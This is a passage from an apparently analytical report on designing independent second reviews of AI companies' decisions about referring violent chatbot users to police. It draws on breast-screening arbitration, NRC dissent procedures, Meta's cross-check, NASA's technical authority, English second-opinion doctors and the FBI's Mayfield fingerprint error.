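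Suppose both reviewers had been 85 percent confident. A behavioural expert reads the conversation and recommends a referral, but the legal department overrules the expert, which sends the case to the second team. If the expert had agreed with the reviewers and advised against a referral, the company would have closed the case without a second review, however dangerous the man was.

The confidence rule is probably the easiest to evade. Reviewers who find second reviews slow or embarrassing will soon learn to enter a score of 75 to avoid them. The company could at least check for a cluster of scores just above the cut-off.

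The rule about overruled specialists is most directly relevant to the disputed allegation, reported by Bond, that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled its investigators. Under such a rule, overruling the investigators would be enough to set off a second review, without anyone having to prove the other department's motives.

### Arbitration in breast screening

The best evidence on disagreements between reviewers comes from breast screening. In England, two trained readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes how 46 English centres did this during the CO-OPS trial, which ran from 2012 to 2014. At 13 centres a third reader decided, and at 33 a group of two or more readers did. The paper adds that some centres also sent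 cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, to limit the number of recalls.

In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 of these centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76 percent of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader picked would have raised that to 6.19 percent, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08 percent. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (about 9 percent) that only the second reader had spotted. Double reading with arbitration therefore recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and found more cancers.

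The 9 percent figure probably overstates the benefit a little. The extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so some were less urgent. The first readers also knew that a colleague would look at the same images, and might have been more careful otherwise.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a smaller Spanish study of 28,636 women, reports more modest results. In the study, 5.6 percent of the women went to consensus or arbitration. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The difference in detection rate could easily be due to chance, but double reading had significantly higher sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening catches).

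Disagreement is a useful trigger only if the disputed cases are riskier than the undisputed ones. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women from the CO-OPS trial whose two readers did not know each other's decisions. The readers disagreed about 6.4 percent of women at their first screening and 2.8 percent at later ones, when earlier mammograms were available for comparison. The following figures combine the two groups and count cancers found at the screening, before the next one or at the next one.

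| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wanted a recall | 12,667 | 3,251 | 25.7% |
| They disagreed | 14,262 | 680 | 4.8% |
| Neither wanted a recall | 374,753 | 2,925 | 0.8% |

Women whose readers disagreed were about six times as likely to have cancer as women whose readers both saw nothing worrying, which is a strong case for looking again at disputed images. The table could be compiled only because screening programmes largely avoid the selective-labels problem. A cancer that readers miss usually becomes apparent within a few years, and the programme can match the diagnosis to the old mammogram. No AI company has a comparable record for the users it took no action against.

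Norway's programme uses a rule close to a confidence rule. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2, "probably benign", from either radiologist is enough to send the case to a consensus discussion. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women under this system. In about 7 percent of cases, one radiologist gave a 1 and the other a higher score. These cases accounted for 697, or 23 percent, of the 3,024 cancers that screening found. That share is much larger than in the English data, perhaps partly because a Norwegian radiologist can record mild doubt without voting for a recall. An AI company could copy this by giving reviewers an option between "refer" and "don't refer".

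The rate of disagreement also depends on who is reviewing. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) found that at a Scottish breast clinic, an experienced team disagreed on 0.7 percent of mammograms and a less experienced one on 2.5 percent. A company's reviewers may therefore seldom disagree because they are skilled, or because they trained together and share the same blind spots, and the rate alone won't show which.

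Reading every case twice takes a lot of staff time, and companies will be tempted to use an AI model as one of the readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past mammograms from two London centres. They replaced the second reader's decisions with those of a Google system and asked pairs of human readers to arbitrate. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Overall accuracy was at least about as good as with two human readers. But the arbitrators also overruled the system in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer. This was partly understandable, because in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location the system had marked the wrong place.

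*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* likewise found that an AI reader raised the number of arbitration readings by 60 percent, while total reading time fell by about a third. An AI reviewer of chats could plausibly also create more disputes for humans to settle, with the same risk that they dismiss a correct warning because the AI explained it badly.

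The comparison is limited. Mammography readers in the English trial had to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and a biopsy can check their judgments. People who judge threats in chats get very little feedback of this kind, so their disagreements may contain more noise.

### Dissent at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its staff start a formal second review by filing a "differing professional opinion". Because a recorded dissent triggers the review, nobody has to examine every decision twice.

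Under the NRC's (2023) rules for the programme, nearly all employees and contractors may file. Commissioners and some confidential or policy-making appointees may not, and lawyers may not file about disputes in which they represent the agency. The filer must disagree with a position the agency has already adopted, since a separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. After trying to settle the matter informally, the filer submits a written statement explaining the disagreement, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and how urgent it is.

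A panel, normally of three people, then examines the issue, and the filer can propose candidates for one seat. The chair usually comes from a different office and can never be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the agency excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel is not supposed to consider the filer's qualifications or motives.

But the panel only advises the head of the office that produced the disputed document, who normally makes the decision. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a second team that could tell the head of investigations that a decision was wrong but couldn't overturn it.

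It is hard to establish how often a filing changes the decision. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions filed since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but these counts do not show how many filers won. In an earlier assessment, the NRC reported that it had accepted nine opinions and closed two by the end of 2005, and that those two had led to improvements, but two cases chosen by the agency itself are weak evidence.

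*Obstruction of Injustice*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, describes two panels that sided with the dissenter. One concluded that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station, and the other that it had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska without justification. The panels thus found the NRC too lenient in one case and too severe in the other, which in chat moderation would correspond to a missed threat and a mistaken referral. The cases are hand-picked, so they show that the process can vindicate a dissenter but not how often it does.

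Slow review has been a persistent problem. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute at the Palo Verde plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had exploded. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without the second generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. NRC staff filed dissents against the agency's approval. Under the 2023 target of 135 business days for deciding such a dissent, an answer could arrive months after the 62 days were over.

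The NRC changed the process in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now aims to decide differing professional opinions within 11 to 21 business days. A screening tool ranks each dispute by its importance for safety, and the staff who handle it set aside their other work. Congress had asked the NRC to respond in proportion to a dispute's safety significance, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had argued for the same. The agency's two trials of the faster timetable, both on draft decisions, took 7.5 business days on average.

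Staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. An AI company would therefore probably not be overwhelmed by formal dissents. It would have to handle them much faster, though, because even 11 business days is far too long for a threat that someone considers imminent.

### Assigning someone to disagree

If real dissent is rare, a company could assign one employee to argue for a referral in every difficult case, whatever that person believes. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees.

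*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who heard a genuine minority view with people who heard a colleague play devil's advocate. Those who heard the genuine dissenter came up with more and better proposals. A companion study from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, found that the devil's advocate tended to make people think up more arguments for the view they already held. One plausible reason is that listeners can treat a role-player's objections as a game.

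The experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals, not whether a group reached the right decision about something like a threat, so they don't settle the matter for AI companies. But using an assigned dissenter to trigger a second review has another drawback, because an objection that someone must raise to every decision doesn't show which decisions are doubtful. A devil's advocate may still improve the first discussion, but the second team needs to hear from people who sincerely disagree.

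### When everyone agrees and is wrong

When reviewers make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the mistake doesn't trigger deliberation. In the data from Quinn and colleagues, neither reader had wanted a recall for 2,925 women who had cancer, more than four times the 680 women with cancer whose readers had disagreed. In Norway, 911 women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, and both radiologists had given 735 of them a normal score.

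Not all of those were mistakes, since some of the tumours had probably not yet grown enough to see. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts who knew about the later cancer could find it in only 20 to 25 percent of the old mammograms. A further review would not have caught most of the others. It would presumably also miss some violent users, who reveal nothing in their chats or decide to act months later.

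The usual reply to this objection is to audit a random sample of unanimous cases. Such an audit will catch few of the rare dangerous users (see the 77 percent figure above), but a company can use it to check whether its reviewers tend to agree for bad reasons. The company could get more out of the same effort by sampling more heavily from riskier categories, such as users who have mentioned both a weapon and a target.

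A second review could also re-examine unanimous decisions to act. A breast clinic in Bath discusses every proposed recall at a weekly meeting, even when both readers agree. *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* (Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2023) reports that the meeting considered 395 patients over 18 months and decided not to recall 183 of them. In content moderation, a similar check before each call to the police could catch mistaken referrals, and a delay of a few hours might be acceptable when the danger isn't immediate.

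Reviewers can also agree unanimously because they are all correctly applying a bad rule. To catch this, the dissent form should let a reviewer write that the decision follows the rule but the rule is wrong. The NRC allows challenges to its policies as well as to its technical findings.

### Managers who discourage dissent

If a second review happens only when someone records an objection, managers can avoid one simply by making it unpleasant to object. In 2000, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, an audit by the agency's inspector general, reported that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers and saw many management actions as retaliation. These were perceptions, so some of those managers may have done nothing wrong, but the perception is enough to stop people from filing. In 2014, after the agency had overhauled the programme,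 NRC figures showed that 15 percent of staff were still unwilling to use it.

Anonymous votes taken before any discussion would help. A junior reviewer who votes first cannot copy a senior colleague, and a manager cannot talk someone out of an objection the software has already recorded. This is better than the NRC's practice of encouraging informal talks first. That practice makes sense among engineers with time to spare, but it gives a reluctant manager an early chance to suppress a dispute.

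Anonymity depends on how many people take part in the decision. A lone vote for a referral could have stayed secret among the dozen or so employees who reportedly debated the Tumbler Ridge account, but with two reviewers, everyone would know who cast it. The NRC lets a manager file on behalf of an employee who wants to stay unnamed. A large company could do the same, though the manager would need some courage. The split-verdict and low-confidence rules have an advantage here because nobody has to file a complaint and reviewers only fill in a form that everyone fills in.

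### Dissent as evidence in court

Company lawyers may dislike a deliberation trigger because employees would routinely write messages that could be used against the company in court. If a reviewer wrote "I think he'll do it, call the police" and the user then killed someone, that message would be especially damaging. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant internal documents, and a court will often admit what an employee wrote about their own work as evidence against the employer. Attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice, but sending a lawyer a copy of a reviewer's note does not make the note privileged.

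The fear is reasonable, given the lawsuits against OpenAI and the regulator's order for documents that The Canadian Press reported. A cautious lawyer might well tell reviewers to discuss difficult cases by phone, and the trigger would then stop working even though no one had abolished it.

However, leaving dissent unrecorded does not keep it secret, as the press coverage of the June 2025 debate shows. OpenAI says that parts of the plaintiffs' version are false, and a dated record of who recommended what could have helped it prove that. A company that recorded an objection and promptly had a separate team examine it could also argue that it took the warning seriously, even if the second team got the answer wrong. A company is probably in the worst position if it records objections and then does nothing about them.

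A company can reduce the risk by collecting votes and confidence scores with very little free text. A score of 60 percent is still evidence, but it is unlikely to make headlines. Without a sentence of explanation, though, the second team may not notice the link between two messages.

Lawmakers could go further and shield these records. Many US states restrict the use of hospital peer review records in lawsuits so that doctors will speak frankly when they assess each other's work. The same protection for AI companies would make it safer to put honest dissent in writing. It could also have kept the families from seeing any written recommendation about the Tumbler Ridge account.

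## How second reviewers are kept separate from the first

Structural separation means giving second reviewers different managers, incentives and case duties from first reviewers. A second reviewer who shares the first reviewer's manager and queue has many of the same reasons to reach the same answer. The degree of separation can range from asking a colleague at the next desk to review the case to sending it to an organisation the company doesn't control.

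Separating the reviewers is meant to weaken pressures that have nothing to do with whether the user is dangerous. Reviewers may not want to embarrass a colleague. If their manager counts closed cases, they have a reason to close this one quickly. Company lawyers worry about lawsuits, either for ignoring a threat or for handing over private messages, and public relations staff worry about how the decision would look in a newspaper. The table gives rough estimates, based on reasoning rather than measurement, of how much of each pressure remains under five arrangements.

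| Who does the second review | Loyalty to colleagues | Workload targets | Legal exposure | Public relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person on the same team | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Another team under the same manager | Weaker | Weaker | Remains | Remains |
| A team with another reporting line | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Remains | Weaker |
| An outside expert with a vote | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Weaker | Weaker |
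| An outside body | Gone | Depends on the body | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |

A colleague on the same team can still catch slips. In the invented case of the dismissed man who asked about car parks and rifles, a second reviewer might connect two questions that a tired first reviewer had read separately. But she may be reluctant to overrule someone she has to keep working with.

A second team with its own targets has less reason to hurry or to protect anybody. The separation is weaker if one head of safety runs both teams, because the chief executive learns from every reversal that something went wrong in that person's department.

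A separate reporting line deals with this problem, and the NRC does roughly this when it picks the chair of a dissent panel from another office. At OpenAI, Kwon says that both the investigators and the legal department report to him, so a second team would have to sit outside his part of the company. Its members would still work for Altman, and a lawsuit against OpenAI would still threaten their jobs and shares.

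An outside psychologist with other clients can afford to lose the contract, but the company may still choose not to renew it if the psychologist keeps voting for inconvenient referrals. An outside body with its own budget is the hardest for the company to pressure, but it has the least direct access to the evidence and may face pressure from others, such as a government that wants more referrals.

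### Meta's cross-check

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the fullest public account of a second review at an online platform. It describes cross-check, which Meta runs on Facebook and Instagram. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and asked for this opinion after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen.

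Meta built cross-check to prevent over-enforcement, the removal of posts that break no rule, according to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). The system has no matching step for harmful posts that the first review wrongly left up. A chatbot company that copied it would double-check decisions to call the police but not decisions against calling them.

Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. It chose cases for a second review in two ways. Some accounts were on lists that guaranteed extra human review of any post flagged as a violation. From 2021, software also picked posts from ordinary users, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the topic, the likely audience and the chance that the first decision was wrong. Those posts got a second review only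 if staff had time left over. Otherwise, Meta applied the original decision after two to four days.

The lists included governments, news organisations, advertisers, celebrities and users whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake. When choosing whom to add, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made an error. A single employee could add an account without anyone checking. The United States and Canada, where Meta earns the most per person, had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42 percent of the posts reviewed through the lists.

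A post from a listed account could go through five reviews before Meta took it down:

1. Software or a human reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country looks at it.
3. A specialist group, the Early Response Team, reviews it. This team can grant exceptions, for instance for newsworthy posts, and is the first that can order removal.
4. The same team reviews it again with policy experts and with the public policy, communications and legal departments.
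5. Senior leaders decide.

If reviewers at any stage after the first found the post acceptable, it stayed up and the process ended.

Disagreement inside Meta about what to do was one of the things that could trigger the fourth review. This is a deliberation trigger, though it was optional and applied to a tiny share of posts. Under Meta's documented procedure, the dispute went to a group that included the departments responsible for the company's reputation, legal risk and government relations, rather than to people with more distance from its interests. The review therefore became less separate as the case became harder. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege something similar about the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI denies.

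Extra reviews also took time. Meta's targets for the regional team ranged from 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the possible violation was. The average time to a final decision for listed accounts was more than five days. It was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. The posts generally stayed visible during this time, when most people would see them. In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. According to press reports that the Oversight Board cites, the video stayed up for over a day and was viewed 56 million times. Meta blamed a backlog. It removed the video but did not disable his account, which it admitted would have been the normal penalty.

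It is unclear whether the additional reviews made decisions more accurate. Meta measured success by the overturn rate, the share of posts that a later reviewer cleared after the first review had found a violation. This rate ranged from 30 to 90 percent in different periods for listed accounts, and was around 70 to 80 percent for posts chosen by software. Many of the reversals were presumably right, but clearing a celebrity's post to avoid a dispute raises the overturn rate just as much as correcting a real mistake. Meta gave the Board no data to show that it tracked which reversals were correct.

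### The Board's advice and Meta's reply

The most relevant of the Board's 32 recommendations was that posts important for human rights should be reviewed without weighing business considerations, by a team that does not report to public policy or government relations staff, or to anyone who manages Meta's relationship with the user concerned. The Board reasoned that public policy staff lobby governments, so they have a conflict of interest when a minister's post comes up for removal. It also wanted at least two people from different teams to approve each addition to the lists.

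Meta agreed to carry out 11 recommendations fully and 15 in part, declined five, and said it would look into the feasibility of one. It gave only a partial answer on separation from public policy staff. Global Operations, which manages the lists, already had a different reporting structure from public policy, and Meta said this helped keep reviews independent. But Global Operations would still consult public policy about individual decisions, and the legal and partnerships teams would still decide who belonged on three of the six lists. Meta added that "all teams ultimately ladder up to the same leadership" whatever their reporting lines.

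That last remark is true of any company, so it is worth asking where two reporting lines meet as well as whether they differ. If they meet only at the chief executive, a head of communications who wants to reverse a decision has to persuade the chief executive, whereas speaking to a shared boss may be enough if the lines meet one level up.

Meta also declined to require a second employee for each addition to the lists, because this would take staff away from urgent work. It preferred annual audits and quality checks. An audit would be a poor substitute for a second opinion on whether a user is about to shoot someone, because it may not find a mistake until months later, though that delay may be tolerable for a badly chosen account on a list.

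The Oversight Board has reported that Meta has since cleared the backlogs for users on the lists and more than halved a separate list of exemptions from enforcement. Meta said in its reply that it already hid or removed some of the most serious material while a review was pending, and would explore doing so more often. In April 2024 it renamed the list-based part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

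In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta downgraded its commitment to have specialised, independent teams evaluate accounts for the cross-check lists from "Implementing in Part" to "Assessing Feasibility". Meta was expanding the programme and had moved its regional staff to the final layer of review, so they no longer had time to look for accounts that deserved protection. The measurements the Board had asked for were still at an early stage. Meta had improved its measure of mistaken removals and could time decisions at the highest level of review, but not yet at every level.

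Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that Meta consulted the Board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more users. Meta then put more money into Dynamic Multi Review, which varies the number of human reviews a post needs according to factors such as how widely it is spreading and how much harm it could do. Meta says this reduces mistaken removals at scale, and its most specialised reviewers still handle the most sensitive material. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' attention, but reviewers under the same pressures can make the same mistake, so adding more reviews does not by itself make them independent.

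### NASA's technical authority

NASA took separation further after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle programme had too much control over its own safety, because the managers responsible for cost and schedule could also waive technical requirements.

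The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This addressed the source of the workload pressure, because an engineer whose budget and appraisal don't depend on a launch date has much less reason to favor launching.

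NASA first placed technical authority under its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and health. The people who hold it work closely with each project, but the project doesn't control their funding. If they and the project manager disagree, either side can take the dispute up its own chain of command, as far as the agency's administrator.

The arrangement faced a hard test before the shuttle *Discovery*'s July 2006 flight, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might again come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections but decided to launch, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, but that doesn't settle who was right, because even a flight with a serious risk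 of disaster will usually succeed.

Although the dissenters had no veto, their separation meant that their objection reached the top of the agency before the launch and that one named person had to take responsibility for overruling it. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say who took responsibility for overruling the objection in the case of the Tumbler Ridge account.

NASA's technical authority is also responsible for the requirements themselves, as well as their application to each case, which may matter even more for chatbot companies. A second team at OpenAI with the same power could have lowered the June 2025 threshold for referrals, or at least demanded a reason for keeping it.

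### Second opinion doctors in England

English mental health law gives an outside doctor a binding say in individual cases. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, a hospital can medicate a detained patient for a mental disorder without consent for an initial period, which the Act set at three months. After that, if the patient refuses or cannot consent, the hospital normally needs a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor. Electroconvulsive therapy for a patient who cannot consent requires a certificate from the start, except in an emergency.

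The Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, appoints these doctors, so the treating psychiatrist cannot choose a friend and the hospital cannot drop a doctor who disagrees too often. The appointed doctor reviews the treatment plan and must consult two people who have been professionally involved in the patient's care, one a nurse and the other neither a nurse nor a doctor. The doctor can approve all of the plan, part of it or none. The hospital has no authority to continue treatment without the doctor's certificate of approval, apart from a narrow exception for urgent treatment.

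This removes most of the pressure from loyalty, hospital workload and the hospital's reputation, but professional deference remains. The second doctor belongs to the same profession as the first and may see the patient only once, so they may be tempted to trust a psychiatrist who has treated that patient for months. How often second doctors change a plan is only a partial guide to their independence, because a change can be as small as a lower maximum dose, and an unchanged plan may already have been good.

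A second opinion becomes necessary because time has passed and the patient has not consented, even if the treating psychiatrist has no doubts. A chatbot company has no equivalent of the patient's refusal, since neither the user nor a possible victim knows that anyone is discussing the case. It could still copy the method of appointment by having someone other than the head of investigations choose which expert reads which conversation.

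### Outside experts at AI companies

Outside experts have helped OpenAI revise its referral criteria. In its April description, the company also says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but does not say whether they are outsiders or staff.

OpenAI's description doesn't give the experts a vote. "Help" most naturally means that they give advice, which the investigators or their superiors can reject. The company hasn't explained who decides which cases are difficult enough to show them. Presumably its own staff do, and OpenAI pays for the experts' time. If so, the experts match the fourth row of the table, except that they have no vote. They may well improve the decision, because a clinician can recognise things in a conversation that a content moderator would miss. But they can't correct decisions on cases they aren't shown, or stop an executive from ignoring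 their advice.

Canada has asked OpenAI to do more. On 4 March 2026, AI minister Solomon spoke to Altman by video call and afterwards listed what the company had agreed to do. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI would assess how Canadian specialists in privacy, mental health and policing could help it find and review high-risk cases among Canadian users. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) quotes Solomon as saying, more strongly, that the company "would include" such experts in the process.

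The difference matters because a company can assess an idea and then drop it. In its statement to BetaKit, OpenAI mentioned stronger referral criteria and better attention to "country and community context", neither of which requires an outsider to read conversations. It is unclear whether any Canadian expert has since joined a review. The experts OpenAI described in April could include Canadians, but they could equally be people the company was already using.

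The plan would also need to settle whether the privacy specialist and the police specialist each have a vote and what happens when they split, since they will often want opposite things. If the police specialist is a serving officer, showing them a user's messages means OpenAI has in effect reported that user to the police before the panel has decided whether to do so. A retired officer or a civilian threat assessor would avoid this.

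Solomon said Altman had agreed to re-review previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standards. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. If the company does re-review them, the choice of reviewers will affect what it finds. The original investigators could apply the new criteria well enough to cases they remember as falling just short of the old ones, but they would be less likely to notice that they had misread someone the first time.

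### What an outside body can see

Solomon planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine a report from OpenAI on its systems for identifying high-risk and repeat offenders. The institute would be independent of OpenAI, but it would examine OpenAI's own description of those systems and would not decide cases.

Meta's Oversight Board has more power because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, although its broader policy opinions are only advice. GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* notes that the Board operates independently but Meta funds it. The Board still criticizes Meta publicly. The same digest reports that it sharply rebuked Meta for cutting back fact-checking, and the Board's cross-check opinion is also critical.

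The Board has had more difficulty getting information than money. It learned about cross-check only because it asked a question while considering Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, and it later concluded that Meta had not been fully forthcoming. For the 2022 opinion, the Board asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partially and five not at all. The Board also asked repeatedly for the list of protected accounts, and after almost five months Meta sent limited data without names, citing users' privacy. In May and June 2022, about 35 percent of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board.

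The Board was formally free to reach any conclusion, but Meta controlled much of what the Board could review. An outside body reviewing police referrals would face a worse version of this problem, because the conversations are private and nobody outside the company knows which ones to ask for. It would help if software automatically sent every disputed case to the outside body. The company could then not hold back the embarrassing ones, though it could still discourage staff from recording disputes.

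Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* refers to the Board's first review of account-level enforcement, which concerns people's presence on the platform and not just single posts. This brings the Board a little closer to this kind of work, because account-level enforcement resembles banning a chatbot user more than removing a photograph does. But the Board has admitted to "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, and it would probably find private chats even harder to review from that distance than public posts.

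### Losing context and expertise

The main objection to separation is that the second reviewer knows less about the case. A first reviewer may have spent hours reading a user's messages and know their slang, running jokes and references to a video game. A second reviewer who gets a two-page summary could mistake a quotation from the game for a threat, or dismiss a real threat as a quotation.

This happened in a mild form at Meta, at least in how the process was structured. The Early Response Team could grant exceptions and order removals, but Meta did not require its members to know the language or the region. They relied on translations and notes from the regional team, and Meta conceded that translations were imperfect. The reviewers with the most authority had the least direct knowledge of what a post meant, so any misunderstanding by the regional team could carry over into their decision.

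Few people are also trained to judge whether someone who talks about violence will commit it, and a company that splits eight of them into two teams may end up with two weak teams. Meta's experience supports this worry, since its choices about whom to protect suffered when it moved its regional experts to the final layer of cross-check.

Second reviewers can share evidence with the first team without sharing its managers. England's appointed doctors must talk to a nurse who knows the patient, but the nurse doesn't sign the certificate or choose the doctor. NASA's technical authorities work alongside the engineers whose projects they check. Even Meta's move can be read this way, since it put people who understood the language into the deciding review.

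A chatbot company would give the second team the full conversation and the account's earlier history, not only a summary. The team could send the first reviewer written questions, such as "Why did you read this as fiction?", and use its own translator. Someone outside the investigations department would decide the team's pay and promotions, and would not reward it for agreeing or disagreeing with the first reviewer. The company would decide separately whether to tell the team what the first reviewer concluded, since the team can examine all the evidence without knowing that.

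The reply works less well for the scarcity of threat assessors. Sharing files does not create more of them, and a small company may not have enough for one team. It could pay outside specialists by the case, or several companies could share a panel. A shared panel would get more practice because it would handle more cases, and no single company could end its funding by dropping a contract. However, people outside the company would also be reading its users' most private conversations.

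## What second reviewers see and how two judgments become one decision

A second reviewer who knows what the first reviewer decided may defer to him, even if she has her own manager and all the evidence. In a blind review, the company withholds his conclusion until she has reached her own. Because the two will sometimes disagree, the company also needs a decision rule, which turns reviewers' judgments into one action.

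Much of the evidence on blind review comes from studies of fingerprint examiners, who compare a print from a crime scene with a known person's print. A second examiner often checks the result. Researchers can test examiners on pairs of prints whose true source is known, but a comparable test is rarely possible for conversations about violence.

### The misidentification of Brandon Mayfield

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, whose database search returned Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as one of the candidates. An FBI examiner declared a match. A retired FBI examiner working on contract knew of that conclusion and confirmed it, and the head of the unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for 14 days. By the time the FBI released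 him, Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* describes how the first examiner went wrong. He charted 15 features that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's finger. Ten of them also matched Daoud's finger, so the two men's prints were unusually similar. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger and were not among the seven features the examiner had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. He had apparently read them into blurred areas because he expected to find them. A chat reviewer who knows that a colleague saw a threat could likewise read one into an ambiguous line such as "Friday will be interesting".

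It is less clear that knowing the first result misled the people who checked it. A panel of seven outside experts thought so and called the later examinations "tainted". The head of the unit admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased his review. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. The verifier had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on screen images, and he did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion. The verifier declined to be interviewed. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert from outside the FBI, had also declared a match.

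The inspector general gave Moses's agreement a lot of weight, probably too much. Moses had no FBI colleagues to please, but he knew their conclusion, and he later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A company could make the same mistake by hiring an outside psychologist and telling her the investigators' verdict. Still, the prints were similar enough that an examiner who didn't know the FBI's conclusion might also have got them wrong.

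More worrying, the head of the unit said he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work. But supervisors could also pick another verifier if the first declined to confirm a match, and nobody had to write that down.

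### Experiments on what examiners know

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested the effect of context. They showed experts fingerprints that the same experts had previously declared a match, but falsely told them that the prints were the pair from the Mayfield case. According to The Psychologist, only one of the five experts still saw a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

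Five people is a tiny sample, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any misleading story. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89 percent of their matches, but only 69 percent of those they had rated difficult. At the 89 percent rate, at least four of five experts would change their answers by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments, or in about 3 percent if all five comparisons were difficult. So the story probably swayed them, but it was much stronger than a colleague's opinion, because it implied that the match was already known to be wrong.

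*A Biased Opinion* describes a subtler test, in which participants compared fingerprints after reading an invented DNA result for each case. The DNA result influenced them more when the prints were harder to compare. This matters for a deliberation trigger because it is designed to send the hard cases to the second team.

The largest direct test of verification had less clear results. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, gave 80 crime-scene prints to 109 examiners, who wrongly matched prints from different people 3.0 percent of the time. The researchers sent 17 of the 42 wrong matches to other examiners to check, and none of them agreed with the matches. These checkers seem to have known the original conclusion, so they caught the errors without a fully blind review. However, many of the errors looked clerical, which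 would make them easier to spot.

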